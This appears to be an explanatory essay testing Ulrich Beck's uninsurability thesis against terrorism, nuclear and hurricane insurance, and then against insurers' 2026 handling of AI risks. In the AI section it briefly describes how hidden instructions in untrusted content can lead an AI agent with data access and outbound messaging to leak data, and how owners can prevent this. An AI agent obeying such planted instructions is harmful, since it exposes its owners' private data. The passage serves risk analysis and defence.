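# Ulrich Beck's uninsurability thesis and whether AI risks can be insured

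## What Beck claimed about insurance and modern danger

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist best known for the idea of the "risk society", a society whose politics centre on the dangers its own industry and science produce. Private insurers cover fires, shipwrecks and factory accidents, but Beck held that they would not cover certain modern technologies, above all nuclear power. His uninsurability thesis is that this refusal marks the boundary between risks that a society can calculate and control and dangers that it cannot control. Artificial intelligence is a new case for the thesis, since insurers now have to decide what to do about it.

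Much depends on when and why an insurer declines, so the mechanics of insurance come first.

### How insurance works

An insurer charges a premium in exchange for a promise to pay for a loss that may or may not happen. The policyholders form a pool, and their premiums pay for the losses of the few who suffer them. Suppose 10,000 households each own a house worth $300,000, and one house in a thousand burns down in an average year. Ten fires cost $3 million, so $300 from each household covers them, plus something for the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer doesn't need to know whose house will burn, but it does need the number of fires to stay near the average, and in a larger pool the number stays proportionally nearer. With 10,000 houses, it typically differs from the average of ten by about three, or 30%. With a million houses, it typically differs from the average of 1,000 by about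 32, or 3%.

The arithmetic works only if the fires are independent of one another. If a single wildfire destroys all 10,000 houses, the insurer owes $3 billion but has collected only $3 million. Losses that hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses, and insuring more houses in the same valley makes them larger.

Insurers can protect themselves from losses in several ways. A limit is the most that the insurer will pay under a policy. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named cause of loss, such as war, from the policy. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses, often from international firms that spread their risk across different countries and hazards, such as storms in one country and earthquakes in another. An insurer can also refuse to offer cover. For Beck's purposes, an exclusion and a refusal have much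 the same effect, since the loss stays with whoever suffers it. Limits are harder to classify, and they pose a problem for the thesis that is discussed later.

### Ewald and the exchange of money for damage

Beck took his account of what insurance does for society from François Ewald, a French philosopher and historian of the welfare state. Ewald's central case is the nineteenth-century workplace accident. Any single accident looked like bad luck or somebody's fault, and to win damages, an injured worker had to prove in court that the employer was to blame. But statistics showed that the number of crushed hands and fatal falls across an entire industry hardly varied from year to year, so it made sense to treat accidents as a regular cost of industrial work. A French law of 1898 accordingly required employers to compensate injured workers at fixed rates, without proof of fault, and employers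 could insure themselves against the cost.

Counting accidents showed how often they happened, so insurers could price the risk. Fixed rates of compensation set a sum for each bodily injury that both sides accepted as a settlement, although nobody supposed that money replaced a lost hand. A state that organises both the counting and the compensation can promise its citizens security without promising that nothing will go wrong. Beck treats this as a kind of contract in which the public puts up with dangerous industry in return for prevention where it works and payment where it fails. In *Living in the world risk society* (2006), a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck said that accidents could happen because people thought money could compensate for them.

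Such a contract requires somebody to be able to count the accidents, say where each one begins and ends, work out who caused it and who suffered from it, and name a sum. Beck claims that the most serious dangers of advanced industry no longer meet these conditions.

### The argument, premise by premise

The insurance argument takes up only a few sentences in the English edition of Beck's best-known book, *Risk Society* (1992). Beck writes that the concepts people used to calculate industrial risk, including accident and insurance, do not fit modern threats. He adds, "Atomic plants, for example, are not privately insured or insurable." The effects of a nuclear accident outlast generations, and its victims include people born years later and far away. He concludes that risk calculation, as science and the law have practised it, collapses.

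With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Insurers stake their own money on their judgement of a danger, so their decision to cover a plant or not is a test of the engineers' assurances that it is safe.
2. Insurers refuse cover where the possible loss has no bound, or where it is incalculable, Beck's word for a danger whose probability or extent nobody can estimate from experience.
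3. Dangers of this sort also escape the other institutions that are meant to control them, such as the courts, the regulators and the sciences.
4. The refusal of private cover therefore marks the boundary between controllable risk and uncontrollable danger.

The argument is forceful because insurers have their own money at stake. A minister can dismiss an environmental campaigner as an opponent of the industry more easily than an insurer, who would earn a premium by agreeing with the engineers. Beck later argued explicitly that safety engineers put the risk of their plants at practically nothing, while insurers unintentionally contradict them by refusing to cover the plants. In the 1990s he went further and treated the absence of private cover as the working criterion for when an industrial society has become a risk society. He liked this criterion because it comes from the economy itself,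 so sociologists don't have to impose a standard from outside.

Beck did not base these claims on a study of insurers. In the preface to *Risk Society*, he describes the book as projective social theory "without any methodological safeguards", so the sentence about reactors is best read as a claim that still needs testing.

Beck's step from uninsurable to uncontrolled looks the least secure. A plant could be safe even if no insurer could pay for an accident there and stay solvent.

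### Improbable and still uninsurable

Take a plant with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected cost is the chance multiplied by the loss:

0.000001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1,000,000 a year.

A large power company could easily pay a premium of that size, but no insurer holds $1 trillion to cover the loss. An insurer that saved every premium would need a million years to collect that sum, ignoring interest. Pooling a hundred such plants would not solve the problem. Premiums would rise to $100 million a year, but the annual chance that one of the plants fails would rise to about one in ten thousand, and the first failure would still cost 10,000 years of premiums. Reinsurance spreads the loss over more firms, which helps with a loss of some billions but does little for a $1 trillion loss.

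An insurer could sell the plant a policy with a limit of $500 million. Its expected cost would be $500 a year, so almost any premium would make the policy profitable. After the accident, the insurer would pay the full $500 million, and the victims or the state would bear the remaining $999.5 billion of damage. An observer therefore learns very little from the existence of a policy unless he knows its limit.

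Engineers estimate the one-in-a-million figure from models of how components fail, because no plant has run long enough to measure it, and the models may leave something out. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $100 million a year and the premium was too low by a factor of a hundred. A century without an accident would not expose the mistake, since even at the higher rate a plant has a 99 percent chance of running that long without one. An insurer of houses corrects its prices every year from the claims that come in, but a plant's insurer may be bankrupted by the first claim that shows its price was wrong.

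Beck's argument depends on which of these obstacles stops the insurer. An insurer contradicts the engineers if it declines because it distrusts the one-in-a-million figure. If it accepts the figure but declines because of the possible trillion-dollar loss, both parties may be right.

Beck gives a partial answer in his 2006 lecture. He denies that risk is just probability multiplied by the scale of the harm, and on that view a remote chance of national ruin is not equivalent to a cost of $1 million a year. The engineers' average leaves out this difference, which an insurer cannot ignore. Beck seems right about ruin, but his point concerns how bad the accident would be and leaves open whether the people who run the plant have it under control.

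### Three features of global risk

By 2006 Beck had extended his argument from reactors and chemicals to climate change, financial crises, human genetics, terrorism and, in passing, artificial intelligence. In the lecture he defines global risks by three features that correspond closely to the conditions of Ewald's contract.

**De-localization** means that the causes and consequences of a danger do not stay in one place. Beck divides it into spatial, temporal and social parts. Climate change crosses every border. Nuclear waste has such a long latency that nobody can reliably say when its effects will end. In a financial crisis, the chains of cause and effect grow so long that nobody can confidently trace a given loss to a given decision. All three parts matter in practice to insurers, because a policy covers a stated period and territory, and a claimant must show what caused the loss.

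**Incalculableness** means that nobody can calculate the consequences, even in principle. Beck attributes this partly to disagreement about norms and partly to ignorance that science itself creates. His example is CFCs, a family of coolants discovered about 45 years before the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed, in 1974, that they destroy the ozone layer. No underwriter in the 1930s could have priced a harm that nobody had yet imagined. Beck traces the distinction between calculable and incalculable contingencies to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Keynes gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

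**Non-compensability** (Beck writes "non-compensatibility") means that no payment could make up for the harm. If the climate has changed irreversibly, or terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, compensation comes too late. Beck cites Ewald again, this time for the claim that precaution replaces compensation, and governments try to prevent even risks that nobody has proved exist.

Non-compensability means that no sum of money could make up for a harm. The trillion-dollar example falls short of this, because a rich enough state could raise a trillion dollars. A bigger fund would not make such a harm compensable, so a danger could be fully insured and still fall outside Ewald's contract.

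Beck adds that trial and error does not work for such technologies, because a society cannot permit just a small amount of nuclear energy or genetically modified food. If he is right, insurers lose their main way of learning, which is observing small losses before large ones occur. He overstates the problem for nuclear power, since operators have learned a good deal from minor accidents and near misses, though they are little help in estimating the cost of the worst case.

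### From the 1986 book to *World at Risk*

A comparison of editions suggests that the sentences about insurance in *Risk Society* came later than the German original, *Risikogesellschaft* (1986). *Riziková společnost* (2011) is a Czech translation of the 1986 text. In its opening chapter, Beck says that the new risks endanger life on Earth in all its forms, and then immediately that the occupational hazards of early industry belong to another epoch. The English edition has a long insertion between these two remarks. There Beck says that the concepts of accident and insurance do not fit the new risks, that atomic plants are uninsurable, that the victims include people not yet born, and that risk calculation collapses.

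A translator could have cut the lines, but other differences in the same chapter make a revision for the English edition more likely. For example, only the English version contains Beck's definition of risk as a systematic way of dealing with the hazards of modernization and his description of the risk society as a "world risk society", which became the title of his 1999 book.

The first version of Beck's theory, from 1986, already included the engineers' assurances and the failing institutions, but its opening chapter lacked the insurer who contradicts the engineers. In a foreword signed in May 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl reactor accident, Beck mocks experts who had just proclaimed ten thousand years of probable nuclear safety. He also writes that once contamination spreads, markets collapse, the law cannot grasp what has happened, medical care fails and governments totter, but he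 does not mention insurance in this list. Calculability was already a theme, since a later chapter has a section on whether anyone can estimate side effects.

In *Gegengifte* (1988), published in English as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, Beck explained why institutions fail. He recalls in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) that he developed this account in a dispute with Niklas Luhmann, the German theorist of social systems. Luhmann held that modern society consists of separate systems, each of which can deal with a problem only in its own terms: the economy in prices, the law in guilt, science in truth, politics in majorities. A danger that fits none of these terms does not exist for any of the systems. Beck accepted much of this diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion, that the dangers are real and society cannot cope with them. Responsibility is spread over so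 many bodies that all claim competence and none has to answer for the result. He called this "organized irresponsibility". Uninsurability fits this account well, because the economy has found no price for the danger of a reactor without private cover, even when the reactor's licence is in order and its operator has broken no law.

*World Risk Society* (1999) extended the theory to the global scale. After a decade of debate, Beck (2000) argued in *Retorno a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»* that the theory's basic principles still held and that its global character had become more pronounced. The 1999 book never came out in German. Beck tried to revise it for German readers, but decided that too much had happened in the meantime and wrote a new book, *Weltrisikogesellschaft* (2007), translated as *World at Risk* (2009). By 2007 the September 11 attacks had added deliberate catastrophes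 to the accidental ones, and he devoted a chapter to the insurance principle and his reply to its critics.

### A strong reading and a weak one

On the strong reading of the thesis, a danger is under control if and only if private insurers will cover it. On the weak reading, a refusal of cover is evidence that a society has lost control of a danger, to be weighed with any other evidence. A single counterexample refutes the strong reading, such as a well-controlled technology that no insurer will cover or an insured one that nobody controls. The weak reading is compatible with such cases, but applying it requires finding out why insurers refused each time.

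In the 1992 edition, Beck's sentence about atomic plants gives them as an example of threats that the old concepts no longer fit, without stating a general rule. In the 2009 article he is more definite and calls the new threats "objectively uncontrollable and hence no longer insurable in their ultimate effects". Here he treats uninsurability as a consequence of lost control. If that is true, any danger that is insurable in its ultimate effects must be controllable, which is half of the strong reading. It does not follow that every uninsurable danger is uncontrollable, because insurers turn business down for other reasons too. There may be too few customers to form a pool, or customers may grow careless once they have cover. A regulator may hold the premium too low, or a statute, as with nuclear liability, may have moved the largest losses elsewhere. How strongly a refusal to insure suggests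 lost control depends on how common these other reasons are.

Beck made a stronger claim in the 1990s when he spoke of a criterion, since a criterion is supposed to settle the matter. To justify that claim, he would have to show that these other reasons for refusal are absent or unimportant for the great technological dangers, and the direction of the inference in his own "hence" does not support it. His explanations support the weak reading, even where his most emphatic phrasing suggests the strong one.

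The words "in their ultimate effects" make Beck's claim harder to test. A policy with a $500 million limit on the trillion-dollar plant would not count as proof of control, because it leaves the ultimate effects uncovered. Partial cover is therefore not a counterexample to his claim. But under this wording, insurers are almost certain to refuse any technology whose worst case is large enough, however well its operators run it.

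## What insurers did about terrorism, nuclear power and storms

The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 caused the costliest loss in insurers' history, and most of their US policies did not mention terrorism. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle (2004) found that the insurance system compensated the losses reasonably well, and that insurers and the US government then rebuilt the market so that terrorism cover continued in many places. They present this as a challenge to many of Beck's claims. They also found that insurers' own decisions created shortages of cover and new forms of exclusion.

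Richard Ericson, a criminologist at the University of Toronto, gave a shorter account in *Risk&Regulation* (2004), the magazine of the London School of Economics' Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation. His evidence there is qualitative and covers the assumptions insurers made, the contracts they changed and what executives said at the time, including at an industry conference on the attacks.

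### Terrorism cover before 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, most standard commercial policies covered terrorism without naming it, essentially free of charge, according to *Terrorism Insurance 2005*, a Cato Institute article by Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, risk researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Insurers call it silent cover when a policy covers a cause of loss that it neither names nor excludes.

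After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, a leading reinsurer urged other firms to rewrite their terrorism cover, but they did not. Ericson gives several reasons. Insurers estimated the probable maximum loss in such a tower at two floors. Competition for customers in the 1990s made exclusions hard to sell. The law also limited exclusions by requiring workers' compensation to cover anything that happened at work and property policies to cover fires whatever their cause.

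This history casts doubt on Beck's premise that an insurer's decision to cover something is a test of whether it is safe. Insurers covered the World Trade Center towers without having imagined their total loss. Terrorism was insured in the 1990s although nobody had al-Qaeda under control, which contradicts the strong reading's claim that insurable dangers are controllable. Beck could answer that insurers who included terrorism cover by default, at no charge, were not judging the risk. That seems fair, but then an observer needs to know why insurers offered cover as well as why they refused it.

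### The shortage after the attacks

Insurers could have tried to refuse claims from the September 11 attacks, because policies routinely exclude war and President Bush had called the attacks a new kind of war. Within weeks, the industry told Congress that it would pay. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan put the insured losses at $32.5 billion, nearly twice the previous record, and nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers shared them. Ericson's figure of up to $55 billion was an earlier, upper estimate.

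When policies came up for renewal, most reinsurers cut their terrorism cover drastically or stopped selling it, so the insurers that deal directly with businesses would have had to bear most of the losses from another attack themselves. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, acting for insurance companies, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. By early 2002, 45 states allowed the exclusion for everything except workers' compensation. A year after the attacks, very few firms had any terrorism cover beyond workers' compensation.

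Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. Each dollar of cover cost 276 times as much as before. If the premium equalled expected losses and any attack used up the whole limit, the old price implied one attack in 6,000 years and the new price one in about 22.

Insurers are unlikely to have learned enough about O'Hare to justify a change of that size. According to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, many insurers considered how much they could lose in one place but not how likely the loss was. That likelihood was also very hard to estimate, because government agencies keep intelligence about terrorists secret and terrorists change targets in response to new security. This part of the evidence supports Beck's premise that insurers withdraw from dangers they find incalculable.

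Some insurers soon offered terrorism cover again, though. *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen 2009) follows the debates in Congress from 2001 to 2007 and cites testimony from the director of the New Orleans airport. After September 20, 2001, the airport could get only a policy that excluded war and terrorism. A short while later it received an offer of $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and then one for the same amount at just over $300,000. By October 24 it had also received an offer of a further $100 million for $573,000. The price per dollar of cover had fallen by more than a third within about five weeks.

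No federal scheme existed then, so the offers are evidence against the claim that private insurers could not cover terrorism. But together they came to only half the cover the airport had before. Insurers also knew that Congress was considering federal help, and their prices may have reflected that.

Bougen found that an industry representative at the same hearing stated in writing that terrorism was not quantifiable and therefore not insurable, but said in oral testimony that it was not quantifiable "at this stage". Members of Congress had been insisting that any federal support would be temporary, and Bougen leaves open whether their pressure or the industry's own ignorance explains the change. One member worried aloud that insurers might be taking advantage of Congress.

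Beck trusted insurers' refusals because insurers have their own money at stake. But insurers who call a danger uninsurable while asking the state for help also stand to gain from saying so. Their refusal is then partly a bargaining position, so it is weaker evidence about the danger.

Events in the same months illustrate Ericson and Doyle's finding about shortages. The construction and real estate industries told the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that the lack of terrorism cover had delayed or stopped several projects. Ericson reports that investors seeking profits from the higher prices put an estimated $30 billion of new capital into catastrophe insurance in the six months after the attacks. Businesses that could not afford those prices went without cover.

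### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act required insurers to offer commercial customers cover against foreign terrorism, which the customers could decline. In return, the government committed to pay losses above what private insurers bear, an arrangement called a backstop.

Under the terms for 2005, each insurer first paid a deductible equal to 15% of its commercial premiums from the previous year. The government then paid 90% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer paid the rest. If an attack had cost AIG, a large insurer with an estimated deductible of $3.25 billion, $10 billion, the government would have paid about $6.1 billion and AIG about $3.9 billion in total. The government charged nothing in advance, though it could recover part of its costs later through a surcharge on policies. If the industry's losses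 passed $100 billion in a year, the Treasury would decide how to divide the excess.

The price of terrorism cover halved between early 2003 and 2004. Over the same period, the share of businesses buying it rose from between 20% and 30% to about 45%, according to surveys by the broker Marsh.

Congress intended the programme to last three years but has kept renewing it, and it now runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it again, according to HSToday's *House Passes Committee Bill to Reauthorize the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*. The Senate passed a different version on September 28 that would extend the programme to 2034. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, adds that no attack has ever triggered the programme. The extension was still not law in early December, when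 Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026) listed terrorism insurance among the House's business for December 8.

The Act lapsed briefly in December 2014. According to Senator Crapo's office, in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance then took effect automatically, and terrorism cover became effectively unavailable across the country. Crapo was promoting the 2026 extension and had reason to stress the danger of a gap, but the advance filings suggest that many insurers did not want to carry the risk alone. The lapse was too brief to show what they would sell if the state withdrew permanently.

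### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Beck's 1992 claim that atomic plants are uninsurable is false if taken literally. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, private insurers provide the first layer of cover. Plant owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of liability insurance at each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

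The size of this first layer is useful evidence for the thesis because the Act, as OpenJurist reproduces it, ties the layer to the maximum amount of liability insurance "available from private sources". The $500 million therefore roughly measures how much liability private insurers are willing to cover. For larger losses, the Act relies on the reactor owners and then on Congress.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
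|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, out of annual premiums | $500 million per site |
| Deferred premiums | Owners of the 95 participating reactors, after an accident | About $15 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | About $750 million, or $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above that | Nobody in advance; Congress decides whether more relief is needed | Not fixed |

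The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. In an accident that cost the public $10 billion, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A $20 billion accident would exhaust all three layers and leave about $3.7 billion uncovered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says Congress is committed to determining whether additional disaster relief is required, but this does not commit Congress to providing any particular amount.

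The Act calls the second layer private liability insurance, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as "a nuclear industry self-insurance system". The second description is more useful for testing Beck's thesis because, although the money would be private, no outside insurer has examined the plants and risked its own money on their safety. The owners have promised to pay for one another's accidents, and they pay these premiums only after an accident. An accident bad enough to close other reactors could also weaken the companies that owe the money.

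Capped cover refutes Beck's 1992 statement but fits his later, narrower claim that the new dangers are uninsurable "in their ultimate effects". If the plant in the earlier example caused its $1 trillion loss, the first three layers together would pay about 1.6% of it.

However, the lack of further cover doesn't show that operators have lost control of their reactors, and the cap also makes it harder to infer anything from that lack. A plant owner whose liability ends at the cap has no reason to buy insurance above it, so nobody can observe whether an insurer would sell any. Even below the cap, insurers may stop at $500 million only because they have limited capital to risk on a single site.

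The reason for the cap gives Beck a better argument. The regulator says that limiting liability helped encourage private investment in nuclear power, which suggests that investors did not want to carry the largest losses either. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident, while supporters say the system assures victims of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might deliver more slowly or not at all (Congressional Research Service, 2018). This dispute is about who should pay for an accident, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that the plants were well run.

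### Hurricanes and annual repricing

Beck included climate change among his uninsurable dangers. In her geography doctoral thesis, *Insuring climate change?*, Leigh Johnson (2011) tested what she calls the "uninsurability hypothesis" on insurance and reinsurance against North Atlantic hurricanes. She conducted more than forty extended interviews with people in universities, regulators and private firms, observed thirteen conferences, and analysed company and regulatory documents and data.

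Johnson disputes the premise that insurers refuse dangers they cannot calculate from experience. Climate change makes past storms a poor guide to future ones, yet she found that most of the insurers and reinsurers she studied did not account for it in their daily pricing. They often said that they could adjust prices and policies each year as conditions changed. An insurer that sells a one-year policy needs a tolerable estimate of the number of hurricanes next year, not in 2080, and it can raise the price or leave the market if the estimate gets worse.

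Insurers found other ways to carry the risk. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the firms that build catastrophe models for insurers switched to five-year projections based partly on expert judgement. Investors took on some of the losses through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors can lose the interest, the principal or both if a specified disaster happens. Johnson argues that reinsurers depend on disasters recurring, because heavy losses keep prices up in the long run.

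Her evidence is strong against the claim that a changing climate makes storms uninsurable in principle. It is less reassuring for people who live on the coast, because insurers used the new model results to raise rates sharply and cancel policies, and hundreds of thousands of homeowners ended up with state-run insurers of last resort. A homeowner with a thirty-year mortgage needs cover for much longer than the one year an insurer promises, so annual repricing protects the insurer by leaving the long-term uncertainty with the homeowner.

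Hurricanes also suggest that insurance cover has little to do with control, since private insurers have covered hurricane damage even though nobody can stop a hurricane. To keep his thesis, Beck would have to define control as a society's ability to estimate and pay for the damage. But then the claim that insurable dangers are controllable would be close to true by definition.

In *Against Beck* (2006), the philosophers Scott Campbell and Gregory Currie argue more broadly that Beck distorts the use of probability in risk analysis and does not understand some basics of the insurance industry. Their criticism applies mostly to his premises that insurers refuse cover because they cannot calculate the risk, and that a refusal is a judgement on the engineers' figures. Ericson's work gives this criticism some support. He observes that insurers often cover risks they cannot calculate and protect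 themselves with high premiums, investment returns, reinsurance, limits and strict claims procedures. Calculation is evidently less necessary to insurance than Beck supposed. The criticism is much weaker against Beck's point about non-compensable harm, because whether money can make up for a loss does not depend on how insurers work.

### Beck's reply

Beck addressed his critics' objections in a chapter of *World at Risk*, but he had already qualified his position on terrorism in 2002, in a passage that Bougen quotes. There he accepted that private insurers would keep a role, and said the new question was "how to negotiate and distribute the costs" between businesses, insurance companies and states. This passage and his phrase about "ultimate effects" give him a reasonable defence, which is that private firms can insure part of a danger and his thesis is about the part they leave to others.

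Bougen doubts the thesis even in this form. He argues that Congress and the industry dealt with each of the three features that Beck assigned to global risks. Insurers built models of a danger that Beck considered incalculable. They responded to consequences that spread across places by varying their prices and terms. Legislators treated insurance payments as essential to the economy, although Beck expected money to be useless after a catastrophe.

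The details support Beck more than this summary suggests. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan report that the city of Chicago lost business when the federal government grounded all civilian aircraft after the attacks. The city claimed on its insurance but received nothing, because its policy covered only interruptions that resulted directly from an insured cause. Insurers declined to pay for losses that spread in this way. Ericson concedes that insurance replaces lost capital but cannot replace loved ones or treasured places, which is close to what Beck meant by non-compensability.

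Insurers generally considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorist attacks uninsurable and excluded them from most policies, according to an OECD study cited in Global Finance's *Terrorism Insurance / Holes in the Safety Net*. Under the terms for 2005, the federal backstop covered such attacks only where the insurer's own policy did, so it did not fill the gap. The market recovery that Ericson and Doyle saw was mainly in cover for conventional attacks.

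Whether a market that needs the state counts as insured depends on the test used. Ewald's contract requires only that victims receive compensation, whether from public or private money. By that standard, terrorism cover under the 2002 Act is real insurance, and a society that organises it has kept a good deal of control over the consequences. Beck, however, wanted to use the decisions of private firms as independent evidence about danger. When the government gives a firm free reinsurance, the firm's decisions are evidence only about the losses it still has to bear.

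Beck can therefore fairly say that the terrorism market does not refute him. But if he discounts both publicly backed cover and partial private cover, his thesis no longer distinguishes reactors from hurricanes, since ordinary hurricane policies have limits too.

A better measure is the amount that private insurers will cover without help from the state. That amount is about $500 million a site for American reactors. The amount for terrorism is hard to determine because the government has offered free reinsurance for more than twenty years, and private reinsurers have had little reason to compete with it.

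## Which AI risks insurers cover and which they exclude

In 2026, American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists sell new policies for AI losses. Whether this supports Beck's thesis depends on why insurers exclude AI, since a risk can be uninsurable for several unrelated reasons. In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out criteria for insurability that insurers still apply to unfamiliar risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six.

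### Six criteria for insurability

| Criterion | What it requires | What a failure usually suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | The customer could prevent the loss |
| Assessability | The insurer can estimate how often losses occur and what they cost | Missing data, or a danger that is incalculable in Beck's sense |
| Independence | One customer's loss does not come together with everyone else's | A shared cause, and too little capital to pay everyone at once |
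| Bounded maximum loss | The worst case has a ceiling | Thin capital, or a danger of unknown extent |
| Economic feasibility | Some premium suits both the insurer and its customers | Thin capital, poor data or weak demand |
| No intent or moral hazard | The customer neither causes the loss on purpose nor grows careless once insured | The customer has too much influence over the loss |

When insurers decline a risk because the loss is not random or is intended, this counts against Beck, because somebody does have control. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content, but the agent's owner can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three abilities. Insurers have also never paid for deliberate lies,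 so a company that knowingly exaggerates its AI to investors cannot expect cover either.

The evidence on whether insurers can assess AI risks is harder to interpret. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, found little claims history for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and other content), but it expects enough losses in the medium term to estimate their frequency. That problem is a lack of data, but AI risks may also be partly incalculable in Beck's sense, because last year's claims may concern models that firms have since replaced. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine adds in the same report that a general-purpose model answers such a wide range of questions that it is extremely difficult to foresee every possible incident.

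The six criteria do not separately list two other obstacles, information asymmetry and unsettled law. Information asymmetry means that the customer knows much more than the insurer about its own use of AI. The Geneva Association (2026) names this among the three most serious problems, alongside the maximum possible loss and the size of the average loss. Copyright law, liability law and AI regulation are still changing, so an insurer cannot be sure what it would owe, though a court ruling could remove this obstacle even if AI systems became no safer.

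### A thousand firms and one model

A hypothetical example can help show what happens when losses are not independent. One insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million through an AI error. It can expect ten losses a year, totaling $100 million.

If the errors are independent, the number of losses has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 losses, worth about $31 million. An insurer holding $200 million could pay for twenty losses and would run short in fewer than one year in 600.

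Now suppose that all the firms use one model with one flaw, which has a 1% chance of causing the error everywhere in any given year. The expected total is unchanged:

0.01 × $10,000,000,000 = $100,000,000.

But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other year, which is fifty times what it holds. The standard deviation of its annual payout rises to about $995 million. Another thousand customers with the same model would double the worst loss.

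If the thousand firms were instead spread evenly over ten models with unrelated flaws, one flaw would cost $1 billion and the standard deviation would fall to about $315 million, even though each model would be as likely to fail as before. An insurer's exposure to correlated AI losses therefore depends on both how many customers share a supplier and how well the supplier controls its model.

Leung and colleagues apply their criteria to this problem, which they call foundation model concentration. A foundation model is a large general model that many firms build their own products on. The failure of one meets the criteria of randomness and intent, since the customers do not choose when it happens, but it violates independence. They also judge that the maximum loss is unbounded, because the number of customers keeps growing, and that customers would not pay a premium that reflected it. "Unbounded"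 here describes the insurers' combined bill, not the harm to any one firm.

Correlated claims can also arise inside a single company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of a claim over one faulty unit.

### Matching AI threats to policies

Leung and colleagues listed 55 AI threats, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings from public documents, with language models helping to find and check sources. They found affirmative cover in 243 pairings, silent cover in 127 and an exclusion in 91. In the other 969, the product was irrelevant to the threat or the documents were unclear.

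More than half of the 461 pairings with a position count as affirmative cover, but that share is an upper bound because the coders accepted a product page that named a threat as evidence of cover, without seeing the contract. Each pairing also counts once, whether the policy pays $1 million or $50 million. The coders probably undercounted exclusions, because they matched the industry's standard exclusion to only three threats. They say that a broad reading of its wording would reach many more.

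Insurers most readily cover AI threats that cause familiar kinds of business loss. These include hallucination (confident false output), copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data and model drift, in which a system loses accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data. Employees' unapproved use of AI tools more often has silent cover, meaning that policies neither mention nor exclude it. The researchers found no product that covers the combined losses when one foundation model fails many customers at once.

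The risks insurers cover are a poor guide to which AI harms occur most often. Seven products claim to cover model drift, but only three claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Leung and colleagues cite their own companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents, which found none caused by drift. Drift may well be missing from public records, since a company has little reason to announce that its software has become less accurate.

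### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, AI losses mostly fell under silent cover, as terrorism did before 2001. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points out that cyber or property insurance might pay if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupted a supply chain. In the Geneva Association's survey of business customers in six countries, more than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed their existing insurance covered generative AI.

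In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard American policy forms, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. Verisk told Insurance Journal that the broadest excludes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. The words "arising out of" can apply broadly. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

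W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a wider "absolute" exclusion for its directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. The exclusion, reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, bars coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It extends to claims over a chatbot's promises and a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else used AI.

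More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April, according to Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The insurers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, though AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

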